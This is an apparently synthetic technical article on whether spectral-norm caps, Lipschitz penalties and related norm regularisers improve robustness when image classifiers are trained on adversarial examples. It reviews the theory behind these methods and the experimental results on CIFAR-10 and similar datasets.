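# Do norm-based regularisers still help when models are trained with adversarial examples?

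## Adversarial training, Lipschitz constants and norm regularisers

Adversarial training and norm-based regularisation both make a neural network less sensitive to small changes in its input. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs often fails on *adversarial examples*, which are photographs altered in a way that misleads the network but so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training trains the network on these examples. A norm-based regulariser instead limits the size of the network's weights or derivatives, so that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Researchers disagree about how much a regulariser still helps when the network is also trained on adversarial examples.

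Accuracy under attack still has room to improve. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 46% accuracy under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best figure cited in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) is 74%, from a model trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the scaling law quoted there, reaching a plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations. A penalty on the weights adds very little computation by comparison, so even a point or two of extra accuracy would be worth having.

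### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ takes an input $x$ and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss, a number that is large when the correct class $y$ scores badly. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

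The inner maximum is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst change. The *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$ and is meaningful only when the norm is specified. Under the ℓ∞ norm, $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each pixel separately, while under the ℓ2 norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

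Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed region. Take a pixel with intensity 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The attack computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel. If it is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and the pixel moves to 122. Three more steps the same way bring it to 128, the edge of the budget. A fifth would make it 130, and the projection puts it back to 128. All the pixels move at once in this manner, each by the sign of its own derivative. Under an ℓ2 budget the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the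 total change to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it has grown longer. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the loss at the final perturbed image in place of the original one.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on accuracy under that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that PGD is reliable. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. But many later defences seemed robust under one attack and failed under a better-tuned one, so researchers now tend to report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks run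 together.

### Norms, Jacobians and margins

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. The *operator norm* of $W$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it depends on the norms used to measure the input and output. When both are ℓ2, it is called the *spectral norm*, written $\lVert W\rVert_2$ or $\sigma_1$, and equals the largest singular value of $W$. The other two common cases are ℓ∞, where the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row, and ℓ1, where it is the largest such sum down a column (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018, *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*). The *Frobenius norm* $\lVert W\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries, measures the overall size of the matrix and is never smaller than the spectral norm. For example, a layer $\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$, which triples one coordinate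 and halves the other, has spectral norm 3 and Frobenius norm about 3.04.

The same idea extends to a whole network. Its *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 \quad\text{for all } x, x'$$

Near any single input, the network behaves almost like a linear map whose matrix is the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use this to compute $L$ another way, as the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input. The maximum over all inputs is the *global* constant, and the maximum over a small ball around one input is the *local* constant there, which may be far smaller. An attacker with a small budget can only move the input within that ball, so the local constant matters to whether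 the attack succeeds, not the global one.

How much stretching a prediction can survive depends on how clearly the correct class leads. The *margin* $M(x)$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that a correct prediction cannot change under any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

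For any rival class $j$, the lead of $y$ over $j$ is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has $+1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length $\sqrt2$. When the input moves by $\delta$, the score vector moves by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The lead was at least $M(x)$ to begin with, so no rival's score can equal that of $y$ while $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is below the stated radius.

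For a general ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues replace $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Against ℓ∞ attacks the radius becomes $M/(2L)$, with $L$ also measured in ℓ∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that no better constant holds for every Lipschitz function. The choice of norm matters in practice because most of the regularisers below limit spectral norms, while much adversarial training uses ℓ∞ budgets. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, much larger than the ℓ2 radii these guarantees usually cover.

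Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant is a good measure of robustness on its own. Brau and colleagues followed the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network from a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 was guaranteed to keep its prediction for the same image within a distance of about 0.24.

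### The product bound and its looseness

Scaman and Virmaux showed that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, which in practice rules it out. An upper bound, however, comes almost for free. Let the input change by an amount of length $d$. After the first layer the change has length at most $\lVert W_1\rVert_2\,d$. The activation function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps the rest, never increases a distance. The second layer stretches by at most $\lVert W_2\rVert_2$, and so on to the last layer:

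$$L \le \lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_K\rVert_2$$

This *product bound* is the reason for regularising layer by layer: hold down each factor and the product has to come down too.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a very loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Take two layers, $W_1=\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ and $W_2=\text{diag}(0.5,\,3)$, with ReLU between them. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But each coordinate is tripled by one layer and halved by the other, so the network multiplies positive coordinates by 1.5 and sends negative ones to zero. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The input (2, 0) receives scores (3, 0), a margin of 3. The product bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of $3/(9\sqrt2)\approx0.24$. The true constant gives a radius of $3/(1.5\sqrt2)\approx1.41$, which is exact because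 the nearest input at which the two classes tie is (1, 1), at distance $\sqrt2$.

If both layers instead use the matrix $\text{diag}(\sqrt{1.5},\,\sqrt{1.5})$, the network computes the same function, but the product bound drops from 9 to 1.5. A regulariser could produce this entire reduction without changing any prediction on clean or adversarial inputs.

Scaman and Virmaux attribute the slack to the mismatch shown in the example. The product bound is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is mapped, after the activation, onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions tend not to line up. If they were random, and one singular value dominated each layer, each activation would reduce the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the bound. Five linear layers have four activations between them, so the total factor would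 be roughly 100.

Most of the slack measured in trained networks also comes from the product of the layers' constants. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured each part of the gap for a small image classifier trained without regularisation. Their layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the global constant, the global constant was 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest perturbation an attack found was 1.82 times the radius guaranteed by the local constant. For an adversarially trained version of the classifier, the last ratio exceeded 2.4. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradient they could find, which may be below the true maximum, so 39.9 probably overstates the slack somewhat.

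Results in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) suggest that the true Lipschitz constant is probably not much larger than the largest Jacobian norm at the training points. Khromov and Singh trained a small network on points in a plane, where a dense search of the whole input region is feasible. The largest Jacobian norm was 136 at the training points and 144 in the dense search, while the product bound was 389. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, the product bound exceeded the largest norm found at the data by about 40 orders of magnitude, which is too loose for a useful guarantee. It may still be reasonable to reduce a loose bound during training, though. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained their small network to keep its margins large relative to the bound, the earlier figure of 39.9 fell to 1.42.

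### Estimating a spectral norm by power iteration

Limiting a spectral norm requires its value at every training step, and a full singular value decomposition is too slow for that. *Power iteration* estimates it quickly. The method starts from a random unit vector $v$. Each round computes $u=Wv$ and then $W^\top u$, and rescales the result to length 1 to get the new $v$. This multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of its singular value before rescaling, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates, and $\lVert Wv\rVert_2$ approaches the spectral norm. For $W=\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ and a starting $v$ with equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.15 before any round and 2.999 after one.

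According to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), the error after $T$ rounds is of order $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the largest and second-largest singular values, so convergence is slow when they are close. This is rarely a problem in training because the weights change only a little at each step. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) found that one round per step is enough if the algorithm keeps $v$ from the previous step.

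The estimate approaches the true value from below. This is harmless for a penalty, but a guaranteed radius is calculated by dividing by $L$, so an underestimate makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend that certificates use Gram iteration, a related procedure that works on the whole matrix and approaches the true value from above.

Two papers that both report "spectral norm regularisation" may have limited different quantities in their convolutional layers, the usual layers for images. Such a layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image, and the matrix representing this whole operation is enormous. Yoshida and Miyato flattened the kernel into a small matrix and took the spectral norm of that. Gouk and colleagues objected that this is not the spectral norm of the full matrix, and the two values differed greatly for every random single-filter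 kernel they tried. The remedy is to run power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, which avoids writing out the full matrix.

### The families of regulariser

A *norm regulariser* here means any penalty, cap or rescaling that limits the norms of the weights or of the Jacobian. The table gives the main formulas and the effect of each on the example layer $\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$. Penalties are added to the training loss, with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ setting their strength. Sums are over layers.

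| Regulariser | Formula | Effect on diag(3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ | shrinks 3 and 0.5 in the same proportion |
| Spectral norm penalty | $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum\sigma_1(W)^2$ | shrinks 3, leaves 0.5 alone |
| Spectral normalisation | $W \leftarrow W/\sigma_1(W)$ | gives diag(1, 0.17) |
| Projection to a cap $c$ | $W \leftarrow W/\max(1,\,\sigma_1(W)/c)$ | for $c=2$, gives diag(2, 0.33) |
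| Orthogonality penalty | $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert_F^2$ | pulls 3 down and 0.5 up, both towards 1 |
| Jacobian penalty | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert\partial f/\partial x\,(x_i)\rVert_F^2$ over $N$ training inputs | acts only through the whole network, which multiplies by 1.5 |

Weight decay is the oldest and most common of these regularisers, and nearly every adversarially trained baseline already includes some. It penalises the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of all squared singular values, so it shrinks a layer in every direction. Yoshida and Miyato argued that this throws away information about the input, and proposed penalising only the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. The gradient of their penalty is $\lambda\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the corresponding singular vectors. All three can be computed by power iteration.

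A penalty on the norm is traded off against the loss, whereas normalisation and projection control the norm directly. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues devised to stabilise image generators, fixes the norm of every layer at 1. Gouk and colleagues instead set a cap. After each gradient step, they shrink any matrix whose norm exceeds it and leave the rest unchanged. They also pointed out that Yoshida and Miyato penalise a sum of norms, while the bound on $L$ is a product. The orthogonality penalty comes from Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a defence against adversarial examples. It pushes all singular values towards 1, so that a layer neither amplifies nor shrinks its input much.

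All of these methods act on one layer at a time. A Jacobian penalty acts on the whole network, so it avoids the slack in the product bound, but only at the training inputs where the algorithm evaluates it. It also takes more computation, because training must differentiate through a derivative, and Yoshida and Miyato dismissed it as impractical for that reason. The related gradient penalty limits the gradient of the loss or of a single output instead of the full Jacobian.

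Batch normalisation layers can cancel the effect of limiting layer norms, because they rescale their inputs by the inputs' measured spread. If a regulariser halves the weights before such a layer, the spread also halves, and the rescaling restores the original size. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave this as one reason their method, which includes batch normalisation layers in the bound, could certify larger radii than spectral penalties and Parseval networks. A shrinking margin can also cancel the effect. Dividing both layers of the worked example by 3, as spectral normalisation would, lowers the Lipschitz constant from 1.5 to 0.17, but the margin falls by the same factor of nine, so the safe radius stays at 1.41. A regulariser improves robustness only if training then produces weights with a larger margin relative to $L$.

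### The added gain and three positions on it

Let $\text{RA}$ stand for robust accuracy under a fixed attack and budget, $\text{AT}$ for a model trained adversarially, and $\text{AT}+R$ for the same model trained adversarially with regulariser $R$. The *added gain* of $R$ is

$$\text{RA}(\text{AT}+R)-\text{RA}(\text{AT})$$

To measure what a regulariser adds to adversarial training, we need to compare adversarially trained models with and without it, using the same architecture, data and training budget, and tuning both equally carefully. Most papers on regularisers first report a different gain, that of a regularised model over an ordinarily trained one. A penalty that raises an ordinary model's accuracy under attack from 0% to 20% but leaves an adversarially trained model at 50% works as a defence but adds nothing to adversarial training. The measured gain also depends on when training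 stops. Long adversarial training usually leads to *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data, so a regulariser may look better against the baseline's last checkpoint than against its best one.

There are three views on whether the added gain is real. The first is that the methods complement each other. Yoshida and Miyato argued that adversarial training reduces sensitivity around the training inputs, whereas a limit on the weights applies at every input, including unseen test inputs. The second is that adversarial training already has the regulariser's effect. A theorem by Roth and colleagues supports this view by showing that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian at the data. The third is that layer norms are the wrong quantity to limit, because their product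 has so little to do with how the network behaves near real inputs that lowering it need not make attacks any harder.

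## The case that limits on layer norms add to adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks only the training images, and the robustness it produces carries over poorly to new ones. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) trained AlexNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using PGD attacks. The network classified 99% of attacked training images correctly but only 50% of attacked test images, a gap of 49 points. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21 points.

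Those who expect a regulariser to help point to this gap. A cap on each layer's spectral norm still holds on the test images, and it limits a quantity that adversarial training seems to increase. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. The gap was 9 points after ordinary training and 51 after adversarial training. A theoretical bound on the gap, computed mainly from the layer norms, rose about 45-fold. The gap and the bound also rose together on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. If adversarial training inflates the layer norms, and large norms make a network generalise badly, then a norm regulariser corrects a weakness that adversarial training makes worse.

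### A generalisation bound for attacked networks

The link between norms and generalisation comes from learning theory. Farnia and colleagues defined the *adversarial margin loss* $L^{\text{adv}}_\gamma$ as the probability that the correct class leads by $\gamma$ or less once the attack has changed the input. At $\gamma=0$ this is the error rate under attack. Write $\hat L^{\text{adv}}_\gamma$ for the same share on the training set. Their simplest theorem covers the fast gradient method (FGM), which moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in one step along the gradient of the loss. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of training set,

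$$L^{\text{adv}}_0 \le \hat L^{\text{adv}}_\gamma + \mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2 d^2 h\log(dh)\,\Phi + d\log\frac{dn\log M}{\eta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right)$$

The network has $d$ layers of $h$ units, the training set has $n$ images, and $B$ is the greatest ℓ2 length an input can have. $M$ limits how unequal the layers' spectral norms may be and matters little, because it appears only inside a logarithm. The weights enter through $\Phi$:

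$$\Phi=\Big[P\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P\,S\Big)\Big]^2 R$$

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\lVert W_j\rVert_2,\qquad R=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2}$$

$P$ is the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. $PS$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the input changes, and $\kappa$ is the smallest norm this gradient may have. Each term of $R$ is 1 for a layer that passes on a single direction and rises to the number of directions for a layer that stretches them all equally.

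The proof uses PAC-Bayes, a method based on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the network's outputs move by more than a fraction of $\gamma$. Noise in one layer is multiplied by the norms of the other layers before it reaches the output, which is why $P$ appears. Attacks complicate this because changing the weights also changes the adversarial perturbation. FGM uses only the direction of the gradient, which a small change can reverse if the gradient is short. For example, a change of 0.02 can reverse a gradient of length 0.01, and the attacked image then jumps by $2\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore assumes a gradient of length at least $\kappa$ at every input within $\varepsilon$ of the data. It also assumes smooth activation functions, such as tanh or ELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU), so that the gradient changes gradually with the weights. ReLU fails this condition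 because its derivative jumps at zero, although AlexNet performed about equally well with either kind of activation.

A small calculation shows why Farnia and colleagues wanted to limit the norms. For five layers with equal spectral norms and $\varepsilon/\kappa=1$, the table gives the part of the bound that depends on $P$ and $S$.

| Norm of each layer | $P$ | $S$ | $1+PS$ | $P(1+PS)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
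| 2 | 32 | 62 | 1,985 | 63,520 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.032 |

As the norms fall, the factor that the attack introduces approaches 1, and the bound approaches the one for unattacked networks. The theorem for PGD, which Farnia and colleagues call PGM, has a similar form. Its extra factor can grow with the number of attack steps, but stays limited for any number of steps if $PS$ is small enough relative to $\kappa$ and the step size. They proved a third version for Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), a form of adversarial training that replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation. That version requires $PS$ to stay below the strength of the penalty. All three theorems give a reason to apply the rule

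$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max(1,\,\sigma(W)/\beta)}$$

after each update, where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm. This is the cap of Gouk and colleagues, set at $\beta$. Farnia and colleagues preferred it to fixing every norm at exactly $\beta$ because training went faster.

The theory supports the rule less firmly than the table suggests. The margin $\gamma$ is in the denominator, so a cap that shrinks the scores as fast as it shrinks $P$ leaves $P/\gamma$ unchanged. Rescaling a whole matrix does not change $R$. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the gradient's length is at least $\kappa$ everywhere near the data. Farnia and colleagues found the gradient lengths of a capped AlexNet consistent with this assumption, but they plotted only the training images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in a correct answer,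 so $\kappa$ could be tiny. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that the bound goes to infinity as $\kappa$ goes to zero.

Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by working with the lowest margin anywhere in the ball of allowed perturbations. If a change in the weights moves the margin by at most $a$ at every point of the ball, then the lowest margin also moves by at most $a$, even if it now occurs at a different point. The argument doesn't depend on the direction of an attack, so it requires no minimum gradient and works for ReLU networks. The resulting bound holds for the worst perturbation in the ball and has $\Phi=P^2R$, the same as for unattacked networks. The attack budget $\varepsilon$ appears only in the factor $(B+\varepsilon)^2$.

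This result makes the case for limiting norms simpler. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the extra terms in earlier bounds were artefacts of the proofs, and that adversarially trained networks probably generalise worse because their weights have a larger $\Phi$ relative to their margins. But the bound is too large to predict error rates, which cannot exceed 1. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, it was above $10^9$ even after ordinary training. The bound makes norms a plausible thing to limit, but only experiments can show whether limiting them raises robust accuracy.

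### Forty-two combinations with and without a cap

Farnia and colleagues tested the cap on 42 combinations of data, architecture and training method. Ten used ordinary training and 32 used FGM, PGD (with 15 steps) or WRM. The data were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The architectures ranged from fully connected networks with one hidden layer to the convolutional networks Inception and ResNet. For each combination, they tried four to six settings of $\beta$, including no cap, and chose among them using 500 held-out images.

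The ℓ2 budget was 5% of the average length of an input, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10, which implies an average length of about 49. An image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 would have to be almost white to be that long, so the inputs must have been on a different scale. The 2.44 is therefore not comparable with the 1.74 worked out earlier for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

On AlexNet with CIFAR-10, the cap raised test accuracy under FGM from 54% to 63%. The gains were 11 points for PGD and 4 for WRM. The table below shows these results and some others, giving percentage accuracy under the attack used in training, first without the cap and then with it. Because the table's figures are rounded, the PGD gain on AlexNet looks like 12 points instead of 11.

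| Data and network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | FGM, ℓ2 | 98 → 93 | 54 → 63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 99 → 86 | 44 → 54 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | WRM | 100 → 76 | 61 → 65 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet with ELU | WRM | 100 → 100 | 60 → 60 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 58 |
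| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98 → 72 | 44 → 53 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | WRM | 87 → 73 | 35 → 52 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 100 → 85 | 78 → 81 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | FGM, ℓ2 | 88 → 100 | 88 → 96 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | PGD, ℓ2 | 100 → 100 | 96 → 96 |

Of the 32 adversarially trained combinations, 27 improved, five stayed the same and none got worse. The average gain was about 6 points, compared with about 1 point of clean accuracy for the ten ordinarily trained combinations. Four of the five that stayed the same were on MNIST, and three of those already had test accuracies of 96% or 97%. The fifth was AlexNet with ELU, trained with WRM. Another four combinations gained one point, which is hard to distinguish from chance in single runs.

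The cap often worked as the theory suggests, by lowering training accuracy and raising test accuracy. Farnia and colleagues also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Adversarial training only slightly delayed the memorising, whereas the capped network struggled to memorise the labels at all. The cap also helped in a case where there was no gap between training and test accuracy to close. The one-layer network on MNIST had 88% accuracy on both training and test images under FGM, and the cap raised both figures, so it must have helped the network fit the training data.

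One of their side experiments is good evidence that the norm of the full layer matters. For AlexNet with PGD, they compared the cap on the whole convolution's norm with the version Miyato and colleagues had used, which caps the norm of the flattened kernel. Both runs had $\beta=1.6$ and differed only in how tightly they constrained the convolutional layers. With the kernel version, the two convolutional layers ended with true spectral norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy under attack was 55%. With the full-layer cap, both norms were 1.60 and accuracy was 60%. With no cap, accuracy was 48%.

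The main weakness of these experiments is the baseline. Farnia and colleagues left out weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and batch normalisation, because their theory gave no reason to include them. Almost any regulariser might help a network that has none. In an appendix they tried each of the three alone on AlexNet with PGD:

| Regulariser | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
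|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 |
| Batch normalisation | 100 | 54 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 |
| Spectral norm cap | 92 | 60 |

The cap beat all three other regularisers, so its benefit is more than what any regulariser would give. But the gain that matters in practice is smaller, because nearly every modern recipe includes weight decay, and against a baseline with weight decay the cap was ahead by 5 points instead of 12. Farnia and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ but reported only one strength of weight decay, and a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the lead further. They never combined the cap with any of the three, so the experiment does not show what the cap adds to a network that already has weight decay.

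Another limitation is that each network was tested against the same attack it had trained on. FGM takes only one step, and a network that resists it can still fail against a longer search. The PGD results are therefore better evidence, and they show gains of 5 to 13 points on CIFAR-10. The cap increased total training time by only about 5% for AlexNet with PGD.

### Adversarial training and norm limits as two bounds on one quantity

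Generalisation bounds are not the only argument for combining the two methods. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, treated both as approximate ways to limit a single number. They regarded the network as a member of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a space of functions with its own measure of size, $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$. In the space they constructed, this norm is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of $f$. Keeping it small would therefore guarantee stability at every input, but nobody can compute it for a deep network. Bietti and colleagues enclosed it between two quantities that are easier to work with. For a network with one output,

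$$\sup_{x,\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 1}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\;\le\;\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}\;\le\;\omega\big(\lVert W_1\rVert_2,\ldots,\lVert W_L\rVert_2\big)$$

where $\omega$ increases with each layer's spectral norm. The left side is the most that a perturbation of length 1 can change the output. In practice an algorithm searches for that perturbation only around the training images, which makes the lower bound lower still.

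If the loss changes no faster than the output, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$. The average worst-case loss is therefore at most the ordinary average loss plus $\varepsilon\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$. This sum is the properly regularised objective, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on it, and that bound can fall while the norm rises. Limiting spectral norms instead reduces an upper bound on $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$. This eventually forces the norm down, but the upper bound may first fall a long way without any change to the function, as in the earlier two-layer example. Combining the two methods controls both bounds, which leaves less room for either to move on its own.

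Bietti and colleagues identified another reason why adversarial training may regularise too little. How strongly it regularises depends on the slope of the loss. The logistic loss is steep for a misclassified example and nearly flat for one that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin. Adversarial training therefore regularises less once the training images are well separated, whereas a cap on the weights stays equally strict throughout. This weakening can be an advantage, because the regularisation adapts to the difficulty of the data, but it also lets the network become very steep away from the training images without increasing the training loss.

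They also proved a generalisation bound for two-class problems that requires no minimum gradient. The error rate under attacks of length $\varepsilon$ is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma+2\varepsilon\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$, plus a term that grows with $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. A larger norm therefore raises both the margin that each example needs and the allowance for the gap between training and test data. However, $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ is unknown, so the guarantee is informative only if the lower and upper bounds on this norm are close together.

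To test the combination, Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer relative of VGG-19, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs without batch normalisation, which can undo limits on the weights. Adversarial training used five steps of PGD with various ℓ2 budgets, and the test attack used 40 steps. For each method, they varied the strength of regularisation and plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy. These curves are fairer than single comparisons because any method can gain some robustness by giving up clean accuracy. A regulariser is only worth adding if it reaches combinations of clean and robust accuracy that adversarial training alone cannot reach with another budget.

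Limits on spectral norms did not produce robust models by themselves. Farnia and colleagues had found that a cap alone made AlexNet somewhat more robust, but less so than adversarial training did. In the VGG-11 experiment, adding a cap of 0.8 on each layer to PGD improved robustness, mainly when the regularisation and attacks were strong. In further runs, tighter caps tended to lower clean accuracy, probably because they kept the network from fitting the data well, but they could improve accuracy against the largest ℓ2 budget of 1. For small perturbations and high clean accuracy, adversarial training or a gradient penalty did well without a cap. Bietti and colleagues published these results as curves without a table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They also measured the norm of each layer's filters instead of the full convolution. A layer's true norm is at least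 as large as that of its filters, so their caps were probably looser than the stated values. The cap worked only when they tightened it gradually during training. The combination also tended to help clean accuracy on very small training sets.

The same experiment is the most direct evidence that adversarial training inflates layer norms. As Bietti and colleagues raised the PGD budget, the largest output change they could find near the training images fell, while the product of the spectral norms rose. When they penalised the output change or the gradient, both quantities fell. They suggested that PGD has to separate whole balls around the training images instead of single points, and that this may require a more complex function. The network would then be stable near the training data but possibly unstable elsewhere, and a global limit should help in that case.

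This evidence has two limitations. The product of the layer norms is a loose bound, so it can rise even if the true Lipschitz constant does not. Bietti and colleagues also acknowledged that local stability was enough to protect many CIFAR-10 test images, which presumably resemble the training data in relevant ways.

### A Lipschitz penalty on Wide ResNets and ImageNet

Farnia and colleagues used small networks with weak baselines. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, moved the test to a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, an architecture that was then standard for robust models. Their training objective was

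$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+\lambda_1\sum_i\lVert W_i\rVert_F+\lambda_2\sum_i\log \text{Lip}(W_i)$$

where $\text{Lip}(W_i)$ is an upper bound on the spectral norm of a convolutional layer. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so this penalty targets the product bound directly and avoids the objection that Gouk and colleagues had made to penalising a sum of norms. The penalty also covered the batch normalisation layers, but not the final fully connected layer.

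The new part of the method was a fast way to compute $\text{Lip}(W_i)$. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately and amplifies some more than others, so its spectral norm depends on the frequency it amplifies most. For a small kernel, a search over a coarse grid of frequencies finds the norm almost exactly. On one set of kernels, this took 0.6 milliseconds per layer, compared with 4.9 milliseconds for ten rounds of power iteration, and the result was within 2% of the true value on average.

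Araujo and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They tested with 200 steps and ten restarts, a much stronger attack than those in the earlier experiments. They also tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small ℓ2 perturbations that change the prediction, at budgets of 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Data | Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.8 |
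|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | + penalty by power iteration | 78.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
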